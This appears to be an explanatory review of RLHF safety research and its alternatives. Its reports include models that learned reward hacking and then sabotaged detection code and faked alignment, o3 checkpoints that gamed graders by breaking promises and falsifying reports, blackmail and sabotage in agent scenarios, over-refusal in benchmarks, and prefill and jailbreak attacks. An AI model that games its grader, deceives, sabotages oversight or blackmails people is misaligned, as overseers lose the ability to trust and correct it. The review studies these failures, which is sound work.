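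Anthropic studied this gap in November 2025 by examining reward hacking, or earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A coding model might, for example, tamper with the tests that check its program. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about such tricks, through extra training documents or in the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks that were open to cheating, taken from Anthropic's pipeline.

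As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had trained it to. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases.

The researchers then gave the model RLHF safety training with ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, so a developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

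MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model how to cheat, so their study doesn't show how often this chain of events would begin on its own. But cheating itself is common. Hu, Ward and colleagues note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026) that developers still report reward hacking in recent frontier models. Penalizing the cases that a monitor catches can make the problem worse, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

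Defenders of RLHF can reply that the fault lay in the choice of prompts. More varied safety training prevented the misbehavior in Anthropic's study, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), a smaller experiment, partly supports this reply. Reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness carried over to new domains in one open model, but much more weakly in others. Developers can widen their training data, but they can't include every setting in which people will use a model.

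### Pleasing the grader

A model may also do the right thing in training for the wrong reason. Suppose one model does what its developers intend, and another does whatever it expects the grader (the reward model or program that scores its outputs) to reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, the two models behave identically, so training can't favor one over the other. They behave differently when the grader is wrong or absent.

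In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two cases by changing what a model believes about its grader. At OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code but company leaders prefer double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy adopts the style that its grader supposedly rewards, the model follows the grader over the company.

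Setting the grader's preferences against another party's matters because a model told only what the grader prefers might reasonably infer that users prefer it too. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four tests.

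They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader as training went on. Their choices changed little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

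Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a task it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise after reading each set of documents.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
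| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It mostly stopped lying once it expected the grader to reward honesty. Such good behavior might disappear if the model expects no grading or different grading. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result.

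Reward hacking seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift toward the grader's preferred coding style. The average shift was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version trained to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

How much this counts against RLHF is debatable. The o3 run had no safety training, and the grader in the documents was an automatic code grader of the kind used in RLVR. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF might be more sensitive to what is rewarded in conversations. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and found no increase in grader-pleasing. Olmo 3 is an open model with a public training record, so other researchers can check the result. Grader-pleasing may require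 a more capable model than Olmo 3 or a longer training run, or it may depend on the tasks.

Theory gives some reason to expect reward-seeking to grow. Working out what the grader rewards helps a model in almost every training environment, while a trick specific to one environment earns reward only there. *Physics of RL* turns this argument into a simple mathematical model, in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to win. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety this takes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, provides a more general framework that splits changes in a trait's frequency during training into separate, measurable pressures. The researchers tested it on several models and training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors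 strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

This prediction complicates the usual answer to the chat problem, which is to train in more varied environments. Variety penalizes habits that work only in chat, but a model can succeed in every environment with a good grader either by making an honest effort or by trying to please the grader. Adding environments therefore can't distinguish between these unless some include cases where the grader's preferences differ from the developers' intentions and the developers know the right answer. Testing has a related weakness, since a model that recognizes a test may behave well to please the grader.

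### Shallow changes

Refusals are fragile because post-training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., ICLR 2025) calls this shallow alignment. It reports that once a response starts by complying, the aligned model continues much as the base model would. An attacker who can control the opening words can therefore get past the refusal.

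In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared small aligned Llama models with their base models. For harmful requests, the KL divergence between the two was about 1.8 at the start of the response and about 0.5 later on. They attribute the drop to a training signal that weakens at later tokens, because early tokens influence everything after them. To test this, they lowered the probability, throughout the response, of tokens that the base model favored more than the aligned model did. The success rate of attacks that supply the response's opening words fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and scores on most tests of general ability changed little.

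The experiment shows that the difference between the two models can be used to block the attack, but it is weaker evidence for the proposed cause. The tokens the base model favored were mostly punctuation and formatting. Part of the analysis also compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 assistant, so some of the differences may come from the change of model generation.

The RLHF objective suggests a simpler explanation for shallow alignment. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the model refuses or complies, and the first word settles which it does. Every compliant continuation then has the same reward, so the exact solution leaves the probabilities after a compliant first word unchanged from the reference model. In the earlier example, where refusals rose from 10% to 86%, the entire KL divergence of about 1.6 falls on the first word. On this account, shallow alignment satisfies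 the reward with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model, and it would occur even if training worked perfectly.

If so, developers can address the problem by including responses that begin badly and then recover, and rewarding the recovery. Qi and colleagues tried this kind of data and found that the models better resisted several attacks. Shallow alignment is therefore a serious flaw in common training data, but not a necessary result of learning from preferences.

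### Harmful intent and harmful consequences

Preference data can also be shallow in another way, if it teaches a model to react to requests that sound malicious but not to notice harm that would follow from an innocent one. *OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 pairs of a picture and a question. Each question seems harmless, but acting on the answer would be dangerous in the situation shown. An invented example is a request for the strongest product to clean a kitchen floor, with a photograph of a toddler crawling across it.

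The researchers also rewrote each question to make the bad intent explicit, and in a third condition they gave the model a written safety policy for that type of risk. Two language models scored the answers. The table shows how often several models failed to recognize the danger.

| Model | Original question | Explicit bad intent | Original question with a safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.7% | 3.5% | 9.2% |
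| GPT-5.1 | 34.5% | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| o4-mini | 52.5% | 0.2% | 31.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.6% | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 67.5% | 8.1% | 16.7% |

All five models, which date from 2025, did far better when the danger was in the wording. The size of the gap is partly an artifact, because the researchers built the test from cases that leading models had failed. The results with a safety policy are more informative, because the same models recognized most of the dangers once the policy gave them a reason to look. They therefore had much of the necessary knowledge but didn't use it by default.

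Wen and colleagues then tested preference training directly. DPO on an existing safety dataset reduced the failure rate of LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023, by 38.9 percentage points for explicit bad intent but by only 14.1 points for hidden consequences. On Qwen3-VL 4B, a stronger model, DPO raised failures on hidden consequences from 67.5% to 69.0% with one dataset and to 78.7% with another. The changes in the stronger model were mostly to punctuation, which suggests that it was learning the format of the preferred answers. The researchers conclude that a fixed set of preferences can hold back a model whose reasoning is better than that in the data. It is equally plausible that these two datasets contain few comparisons about consequences, in which case better data would help.

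### Earlier safety training as a buffer

Results are better when a model gets safety training before the reinforcement learning that might make it harmful. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 small chat models from 2023 and 2024 with a reward they could exploit by behaving harmfully. Another language model played the users and scored how satisfied they would be. The vulnerable half of the users wanted encouragement for a bad idea, such as taking up smoking to stay thin, or agreement with their politics. The other half were open to good advice. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated the vulnerable users.

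The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A model can therefore learn only from behavior it already produces. In these runs, each model wrote about 1,500 responses to vulnerable users, so a harmful reply with a probability of one in 10,000 per response had only about a 14% chance of appearing at all. Safety training that makes harmful replies rare can thus protect a model during later training by reducing the chance that such replies appear and are reinforced.

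The evidence for this buffer comes from a setting where the model acted as a therapist. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. To test whether size was the cause, the researchers gave two base models of about 7 billion parameters the same training. Both became highly exploitative, while chat models of the same size exploited users little or not at all, so the buffer came from post-training.

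The relationship with size reversed in two other settings, where larger models exploited users more when giving general advice (correlation +0.81) and answering political questions (+0.72). The researchers changed the advice setting step by step to find out why. Introducing the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. To get close to the protective pattern, they also had to tell the model explicitly that some users were vulnerable and remove differences in the users' writing style. Larger models seem better at acting on an explicit reason for caution, and also at detecting when a user's tone suggests they want approval.

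The buffer can also fail suddenly. One 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no increase in exploitation for the first half of training, then overtook the smallest models in the second half. Its initial responses did not predict this. Production runs sample far more responses than these experiments did, so rare behavior has more chances to appear and earn reward. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that the buffer would be absent if a model learned from responses it had not written itself, but they did not test this because they trained only with GRPO, which uses the model's own responses.

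The more alarming results don't show how much a model with thorough earlier safety training would have resisted. Anthropic's reward-hacking study started from a pretrained model, and the o3 checkpoints came from a run without safety training.

### Which limits are fundamental?

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method's problems into tractable and fundamental ones. Tractable problems can be solved within RLHF, for example by choosing raters more carefully, catching their mistakes, or training reward models that generalize better. Fundamental problems require other methods, either instead of RLHF or alongside it. People can't reliably evaluate work that is too difficult for them, and a model can mislead them. A single reward function can't represent a society whose members disagree. Optimizing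 an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking, and a model can behave badly in use even if every reward in training was correct.

By this classification, sycophancy and grader-pleasing are largely fundamental, while shallow alignment looks tractable. "Fundamental" describes where a solution must come from, not how much harm a problem causes. Over-optimization, for example, is fundamental, but a large reward model, fresh comparisons and stopping training early can keep it small. Casper and colleagues wanted developers to combine RLHF with other safeguards rather than abandon it, and to disclose more about how they use it so that outsiders could check their work.

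Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, defended RLHF in a January 2023 essay. He had always expected the simple version to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it is too late to correct it. He argued for building RLHF systems anyway because researchers learn more about such failures from working systems than from arguments. He also argued that few people will work on the problems RLHF leaves unsolved until someone has built it and seen them. More ambitious proposals, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work, also need a way to learn from costly human evaluations, and RLHF provides one.

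Critics replied that RLHF hides problems by making models look well behaved. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that it helps them create realistic failures to study. Later work supports this answer, since Anthropic's reward-hacking study and the o3 experiments both produced such failures on purpose. Critics also argued that RLHF speeds up AI development by making models more useful, which is harder to settle. One commenter credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and compared the effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought that the chat format and easy public access mattered more, and that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a similar effect.

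Christiano and Casper agree that RLHF is not enough and differ mainly in emphasis. The larger uncertainty is when its failures could become catastrophic. In 2023, Christiano thought that most arguments for catastrophic failure applied only to systems beyond human ability, perhaps well beyond it. He considered it an open empirical question whether models would learn to deceive their trainers despite simple precautions. But in November 2026, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The concern was that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

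## Do newer alignment methods do better than RLHF?

Most newer alignment methods beat the baselines their developers chose, but few of those baselines are well-tuned RLHF runs on the same model. The evidence is strongest for methods that add to an existing pipeline, such as by rewarding particular traits or explaining why a rule exists. The evidence that a method can replace preference training altogether is much weaker.

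### What makes a comparison fair

In a fair test, researchers start both methods from the same model, give them comparable data and compute, and tune the baseline as carefully as the new method. If the starting models or the data differ, a gain may come from pretraining or extra safety examples instead of the method. Tuning can matter just as much. In the earlier refusal example, halving the KL penalty nearly doubled the refusal rate. Researchers who tune their own method but copy the baseline's settings from an older paper could report a gain of that size even if their method has no real advantage.

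A test that uses equal numbers of AI and human preference comparisons shows whether the AI's judgements are as good. AI feedback is usually much cheaper, so finding out which source is better value requires a test with equal budgets. Either test also needs to include harmless requests, to detect over-refusal.

### Replacing human judgements of harm

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels for harm with a short list of written principles. In the supervised phase, the model criticizes and revises its own responses using these principles, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. According to *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), the next phase works much like RLHF, except that a language model picks the better response using principles sampled from the list. Anthropic said the method "partially replaces" RLHF, and people still compared responses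 for helpfulness.

Anthropic wanted to use AI to help supervise AI, to make the governing principles visible, and to change the objective without collecting new labels. It also wanted to eliminate the evasive refusals of the earlier assistant built by Bai and colleagues. An improvement over that assistant does not show that AI feedback is better than human feedback, because the labeler, the instructions and the training stages all changed. Asking human raters to pick the better response, instead of the more harmful one, might have fixed much of the evasiveness.

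*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trained reward model with a language model that answers 167 questions about each response, based on the principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The reward is either the harmlessness score or the average of the three principles' scores, whichever is lower, so high helpfulness can't make up for low harmlessness. The model being trained writes a draft, reflects on it and revises it, and earns a bonus if the revision scores higher.

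Dineen and colleagues compared QA-LIGN with DPO, starting both from the same version of Llama 3.1 8B, which rarely refuses. With the same number of training steps, QA-LIGN resisted attacks better on several safety benchmarks. But the amount of feedback differed. QA-LIGN sampled five candidates for each of 1,600 prompts, each with a draft and a revision, which allows for up to 2.7 million answers to its evaluation questions. DPO had one fixed pair of responses per prompt, and the preferred response came from a different model. Dineen and colleagues also ran DPO for eight times as many steps, but the extra steps couldn't give the model feedback on its own responses.

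### A separate limit on harm

Another approach keeps human labels but separates helpfulness from harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to rank responses on each criterion independently and to label every response as safe or unsafe. They trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harm rankings and safety labels. The cost is positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones. With the KL penalty written out, as in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the objective is to maximize

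E[R(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ τ

where τ is the highest acceptable average cost. A Lagrange multiplier λ, which can't be negative, turns the limit into a penalty:

E[R(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ × (E[C(x, y)] − τ)

Training alternates between updating the model to raise this quantity and updating λ to lower it. λ therefore grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below.

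For any fixed λ, this is ordinary RLHF with the reward R − λC, so the exact solution from the first section applies. Suppose that complying with a harmful request earns 2 more in helpfulness than refusing, that the cost model scores compliance 1 and refusal −1, and that β = 1. A limit of τ = −0.9 then requires 95% refusals. λ settles at about 2.5 if the reference model refuses half the time and about 3.6 if it refuses 10% of the time, and the trained model refuses 95% of the time in both cases. With λ fixed at 2.5, it would refuse only 69% of the time in the second case. Refusal rates vary so much under ordinary RLHF because they depend on the starting model and β. In theory, a limit on harm removes that dependence, although the cost model can still score harm incorrectly.

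Dai and colleagues used their method to train Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, for three rounds. The share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This result compares the trained model with the starting model, and each round added new data, so it provides little evidence of how the method compares with RLHF.

Their closer test used only first-round responses. Crowdworkers gave one overall preference per pair, and the researchers ran conventional RLHF on those labels. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. Workers also agreed more often when asked about helpfulness and safety separately (69.00% and 66.53% of judgements) than when asked for an overall preference (61.65%). The test was still uneven because Safe RLHF received more information about each pair.

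The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and GPT-4 judged all of the resulting models worse than Safe RLHF. This is surprising, because once λ has settled, a fixed weight of the same size has the same optimum. The best weight may have fallen between those tested, such as between 2 and 5, or a changing λ may help when training stops short of the optimum. The clearest benefit of adjusting λ during training is that developers don't have to search for the right weight.

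A limit on average cost also lets very safe responses offset harmful ones. A later method, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty.

### Reasoning over a written policy

In RLHF and Constitutional AI, written rules only help produce the labels, so the model has to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the text of the rules to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

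OpenAI first trained such a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then put the relevant safety policy in the prompt and collected the model's answers, along with chains of thought that referred to the policy. A reward model with access to the policy filtered these examples. OpenAI removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the filtered examples, so that it learned to recall and apply the policy without having it in the prompt. OpenAI then used the same reward model for reinforcement learning. The process needed no human-written or human-labelled answers.

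OpenAI compared its o1 model with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. The o1 models resisted jailbreaks better and also refused fewer harmless requests, a combination that a model can't achieve simply by refusing more. But the comparison isn't a fair test of the training method, since the models came from different pipelines and even different companies. OpenAI attributes some safety failures to models having to respond instantly, so time to think might have made o1 safer even without training on policy text. A fair baseline would be the same reasoning model, trained on the same safety prompts with ordinary preference labels.

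### Rewarding beneficial traits

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a June 2026 OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, has a much closer baseline. It examined whether rewarding good conduct in realistic conversations would improve a model's behavior in very different tests.

A language model wrote the conversations, each built around one of 15 traits and one of 12 domains, such as health, law or engineering. The traits include truthfulness, openness to correction, planning for what could go wrong, and applying the same standards to everyone. Each conversation has its own criteria for a good response, which the reward reflects. In one example, a director wants the status lights on 620 robots to look brighter for a VIP visit in 50 minutes, which would require a firmware update while most of the robots are working. The criteria favor the least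 risky plan that would work, with definite conditions for stopping and a plain statement of the remaining risk.

The baseline and the trait-trained model started from the same point and used the same amount of compute for reinforcement learning. The baseline trained entirely on OpenAI's standard data for that stage, while the trait-trained model had 5% of that data replaced with trait conversations. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model had a trait score of 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. The table shows the results on tests that other researchers and teams built independently.

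| Trait data | Tests | Tests improved | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | All 53 outside tests | 44 | 9.1 points |
| All domains | The 16 tests built from real user traffic | 14 | 3.6 points |
| Health only | 19 tests unrelated to health | 17 | 11.3 points |

Of the 53 results in the first row, 30 were statistically significant improvements and 3 were significant declines. The tests covered deception, reward hacking, harmful actions by agents, and medical advice, among other subjects. The health-only run's score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400 on a test with impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, even though the run's trait data contained no coding.

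In another control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. The gains therefore came from the reward rather than the conversations.

Some of the improvement may come from more frequent refusals. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time across the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When the researchers looked only at cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, seven of the 20 tests measure traits that the training rewarded directly. The average gain on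 the other 13 was about 0.06, and the gain almost disappeared on some tests of deception. On the anti-scheming test, for example, the gain was 0.002 when neither model refused, even though the overall rate of misaligned behavior fell from 68.0% to 39.4%. More frequent refusals may account for much of that drop.

The smaller gain on real user traffic is another reason for caution. If the average gain was 3.6 points on those 16 tests and 9.1 on all 53, it was about 11.5 on the other 37. A model that recognizes artificial tests and behaves better in them would produce this difference, but it could also be explained by the two groups of tests measuring different behaviors.

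The trait-trained model also improved by 7.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. That is a large effect for a small amount of data about honesty and caution, so the two training runs may also have differed by chance. The error bars cover variation between test items, not between repeated runs. Samyani and Jozdien got mixed results with trait rewards on open models, which is another reason for caution.

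The study also tested whether harmful prompts or fine-tuning could undo good behavior. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical guidance, the baseline's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally to a prompt asking for careful guidance. The evidence that trait training protects a model against later harmful fine-tuning is weaker. The baseline in that comparison had received no reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that any long run of reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

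This is a fair test of adding trait rewards to OpenAI's pipeline, but it doesn't compare them with RLHF. That comparison would require a third model whose extra 5% was ordinary preference data about harm.

### Teaching the reasons for rules

Anthropic and OpenAI now both aim to explain their principles to models. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organized its guidance around five values, on the grounds that more capable models need judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI said it was exploring training methods that would teach models why the principles matter. These statements of intent don't establish how explanations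 affect behavior.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured that effect using fictional scenarios in which a model working as an agent could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned it on different datasets.

| Added training data | Misaligned behavior |
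|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The second and third rows make a good comparison because the starting model and type of scenario were the same, the model behaved well in all of the examples, and the difference remained when the datasets had equal numbers of transcripts. The explained reasons seem to be responsible for the difference, although the extra instructions used to obtain the reasoning could have improved the responses in other ways.

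Training on scenarios so similar to the test can improve the test result without improving the model's behavior in other situations, so the last row is more important. In that dataset, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, yet training on it worked as well with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on it also did best in a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

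Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Together, the documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. A smaller experiment used only the stories, and its baseline model was not given this training stage. A control trained on an equal amount of neutral text would have separated the effect of the stories' content from the effect of more training.

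These improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning. But the researchers say their methods "are not a replacement for good RL training", and they do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

The study also shows that Anthropic's RLHF baseline could be improved. Claude 4's safety data consisted almost entirely of chats. Adding descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to those chats improved results on the agent scenarios by a small but significant amount, even though the tools were no use for the requests. Better prompts for RLHF may therefore remove some of a new method's advantage over it.

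### Safety training during pretraining

Developers can also intervene before post-training, usually by filtering harmful text out of the pretraining data or rewriting it. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that this is not enough, because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. They tested this in an invented medical world where they controlled everything the model read. A model that knows which drugs cause which side effects can work backwards from an injury to a drug that would cause it, even if it has never read instructions for causing that injury.

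Their alternative inserts a verdict, safe or unsafe, after every passage of about 100 words, and ends the text after an unsafe verdict. The model learns to judge its own text while writing and to stop when it produces something harmful. In the invented world, filtering out instructions for harm left attack success rates of 30.60% when the attacker supplied the opening words and 43.20% after harmless fine-tuning. With the verdicts added, the rates were 7.60% and 2.20%. Removing every mention of an unsafe outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions was 53.89%, compared with 75.00% with the verdicts.

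The researchers then pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The baseline used the same text and SFT data without the verdicts. Both models refused nearly all direct harmful requests, but the model trained with verdicts was harder to attack. Because the verdicts appeared in both pretraining and SFT, this comparison doesn't show how much pretraining contributed. Neither model received RLHF, which might have narrowed the gap or added to the benefit.

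### Replacement or addition?

The table gives a verdict on each method's main comparison.

| Method | Role of human preference labels | Is the comparison fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Replaces labels about harm | No, several parts of the pipeline changed together |
| QA-LIGN | Replaces them with a checklist | Partly, but DPO received much less feedback |
| Safe RLHF | Needs more of them | Partly, but conventional RLHF received fewer labels |
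| Deliberative alignment | Needs none for safety | No, the models had different origins |
| Beneficial-trait training | Adds to the existing pipeline | Yes, as a test of the addition |
| Explained principles | Adds to the existing pipeline | Yes for reasons against demonstrations, less so for documents |
| Verdicts in pretraining | Comes before any preference training | Mostly, but only against SFT |

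Methods that add to RLHF are easier to test fairly than methods that replace part of it. A laboratory that changes 5% of its training data can hold the other 95% constant, while one that replaces its human raters usually also changes the instructions, the cost and the training stages. This partly explains why additions have better evidence, so the difference doesn't count strongly against replacements.

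Methods that need fewer human labels still use much of the RLHF process. Constitutional AI learns from comparisons and then applies reinforcement learning, and deliberative alignment ends with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Both can therefore lead to over-optimization and teach models to produce whatever the grader scores highly. A written policy makes the intended behavior easier to inspect, but a model must still interpret the policy to assign the reward.

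## How much do models trained differently from the same base model differ in safety?

Assistants built from the same base model can differ by 30 points out of 100 in their average score across safety tests. On one of those tests, the least cautious model fails to refuse harmful requests about 20 times as often as the most cautious. The models share the same pretraining, so it can't explain these gaps. But developers who start from the same base model usually change everything else, including what they want the assistant to do, which makes the cause of a gap much harder to identify than its size.

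### Three assistants built on Llama 3.1

In 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 as base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, along with its own assistants, called Instruct. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built Tülu 3 from the same base models, and the company Nous Research built Hermes 3. These models are now old, but they are still a useful case because three organisations trained the same large base models and one team tested the results.

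Lambert and colleagues gave the models six safety tests and averaged the scores. Higher scores are safer, with a maximum of 100.

| Parameters | Tülu 3 | Meta's Instruct | Hermes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 85.5 | 75.2 | not listed |
| 70 billion | 88.3 | 76.5 | 57.9 |
| 405 billion | 86.7 | 86.8 | 65.8 |

Hermes 3 is far behind at both sizes where it has a score. Tülu 3 leads Meta's assistant by about 10 points at the two smaller sizes, but the lead disappears at 405 billion parameters, almost entirely because Meta's score rises.

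The next table describes the six tests and gives the scores for the 70-billion-parameter models. A classifier called WildGuard labeled each response as a refusal or not.

| Test | Prompts | What earns points | Tülu 3 | Instruct | Hermes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 321 harmful requests, some for copyrighted text | Refusing | 97.8 | 80.6 | 54.7 |
| XSTest | 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones with similar wording | Refusing the unsafe, answering the safe | 92.4 | 87.1 | 89.3 |
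| WildGuardTest | 1,725 prompts, 45% of them adversarial | Refusing | 98.9 | 81.3 | 66.6 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 prompts based on 13 jailbreak methods | Refusing | 86.7 | 71.0 | 56.3 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 300 harmful requests inside jailbreak texts | Refusing | 67.7 | 80.0 | 26.7 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 210 harmless ones in a similar style | Refusing the harmful, answering the harmless | 86.2 | 59.2 | 53.8 |

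On HarmBench, Hermes 3 failed to refuse 45.3% of the requests, Meta's Instruct model 19.4%, and Tülu 3 2.2%. The ranking changes on some other tests. Meta's model beats Tülu 3 by 12 points on Do-Anything-Now, and Hermes 3 beats Meta's model on XSTest.

Four of the six tests reward only refusal, so a model that refused every prompt would score 100 on them. It would score 44 on XSTest. On WildJailbreakTest it would score 50 if the harmful and harmless parts counted equally, or 90 if every prompt counted equally. Its average would be 82 or 89, about as good as Tülu 3's. Tülu 3's score of 92.4 on XSTest shows that it doesn't refuse everything, but the average alone would not show that.

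### A test chosen by one of the competitors

Tülu 3's developers chose the six safety tests and used them to guide their work. For every other skill, they also had tests whose results they did not look at until the models were finished, but they had no such test for safety. Any choice that happened to suit the six tests could therefore have raised Tülu 3's score without making it safer elsewhere.

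Some of the training data also came from the same projects as the tests. Tülu 3 trained on WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, two collections of safety examples with companion test sets, WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest. Lambert and colleagues found many overlaps between training and test prompts. For example, WildGuardMix overlapped with 39.7% of the Do-Anything-Now test and 19.0% of the JailbreakTrigger test. They trained on cleaned versions of the data, which should prevent the model from memorizing test items, but the model still learns to handle the same style of request from the remaining examples.

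Without the two companion tests, Tülu 3's lead over Meta's Instruct at 70 billion parameters shrinks from 11.8 points to 6.5, while its lead over Hermes 3 barely changes, from 30.4 to 29.4. This rough check suggests that the choice of tests could account for a good part of the lead over Instruct, but not of the lead over Hermes 3. Meta's post-training data could also have overlapped with the tests, which would have given its model an advantage. Outsiders can't check this because Meta did not publish the data.

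Ai2 describes the Tülu 3 models as having "limited safety training" and warns that they can produce problematic outputs. A high average on these six tests doesn't contradict that warning, because the tests measure little besides refusals.

### A model built to comply

Hermes 3's low score partly reflects what its developers wanted. In *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) explain that they trained the model to follow instructions exactly and neutrally, unlike commercial models that may refuse on moral grounds. They think safeguards belong in the systems built around a model rather than in the model itself, so they removed refusals from their training data.

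They also chose which checkpoint to release using tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and conversation, none of which measures refusal of harmful requests. Ai2 included a safety average among the scores that guided its decisions. These different selection rules could lead to different finished models even if two pipelines produced the same range of checkpoints.

Hermes 3's score does not show that its training method is unsafe. The 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions had only SFT, because DPO brought negligible benefits at those sizes. The lack of preference training does not by itself explain the score, since Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint scored even higher than the finished Tülu 3. SFT can produce a model that refuses many requests or far fewer, and the developers' aim influences which examples it learns from.

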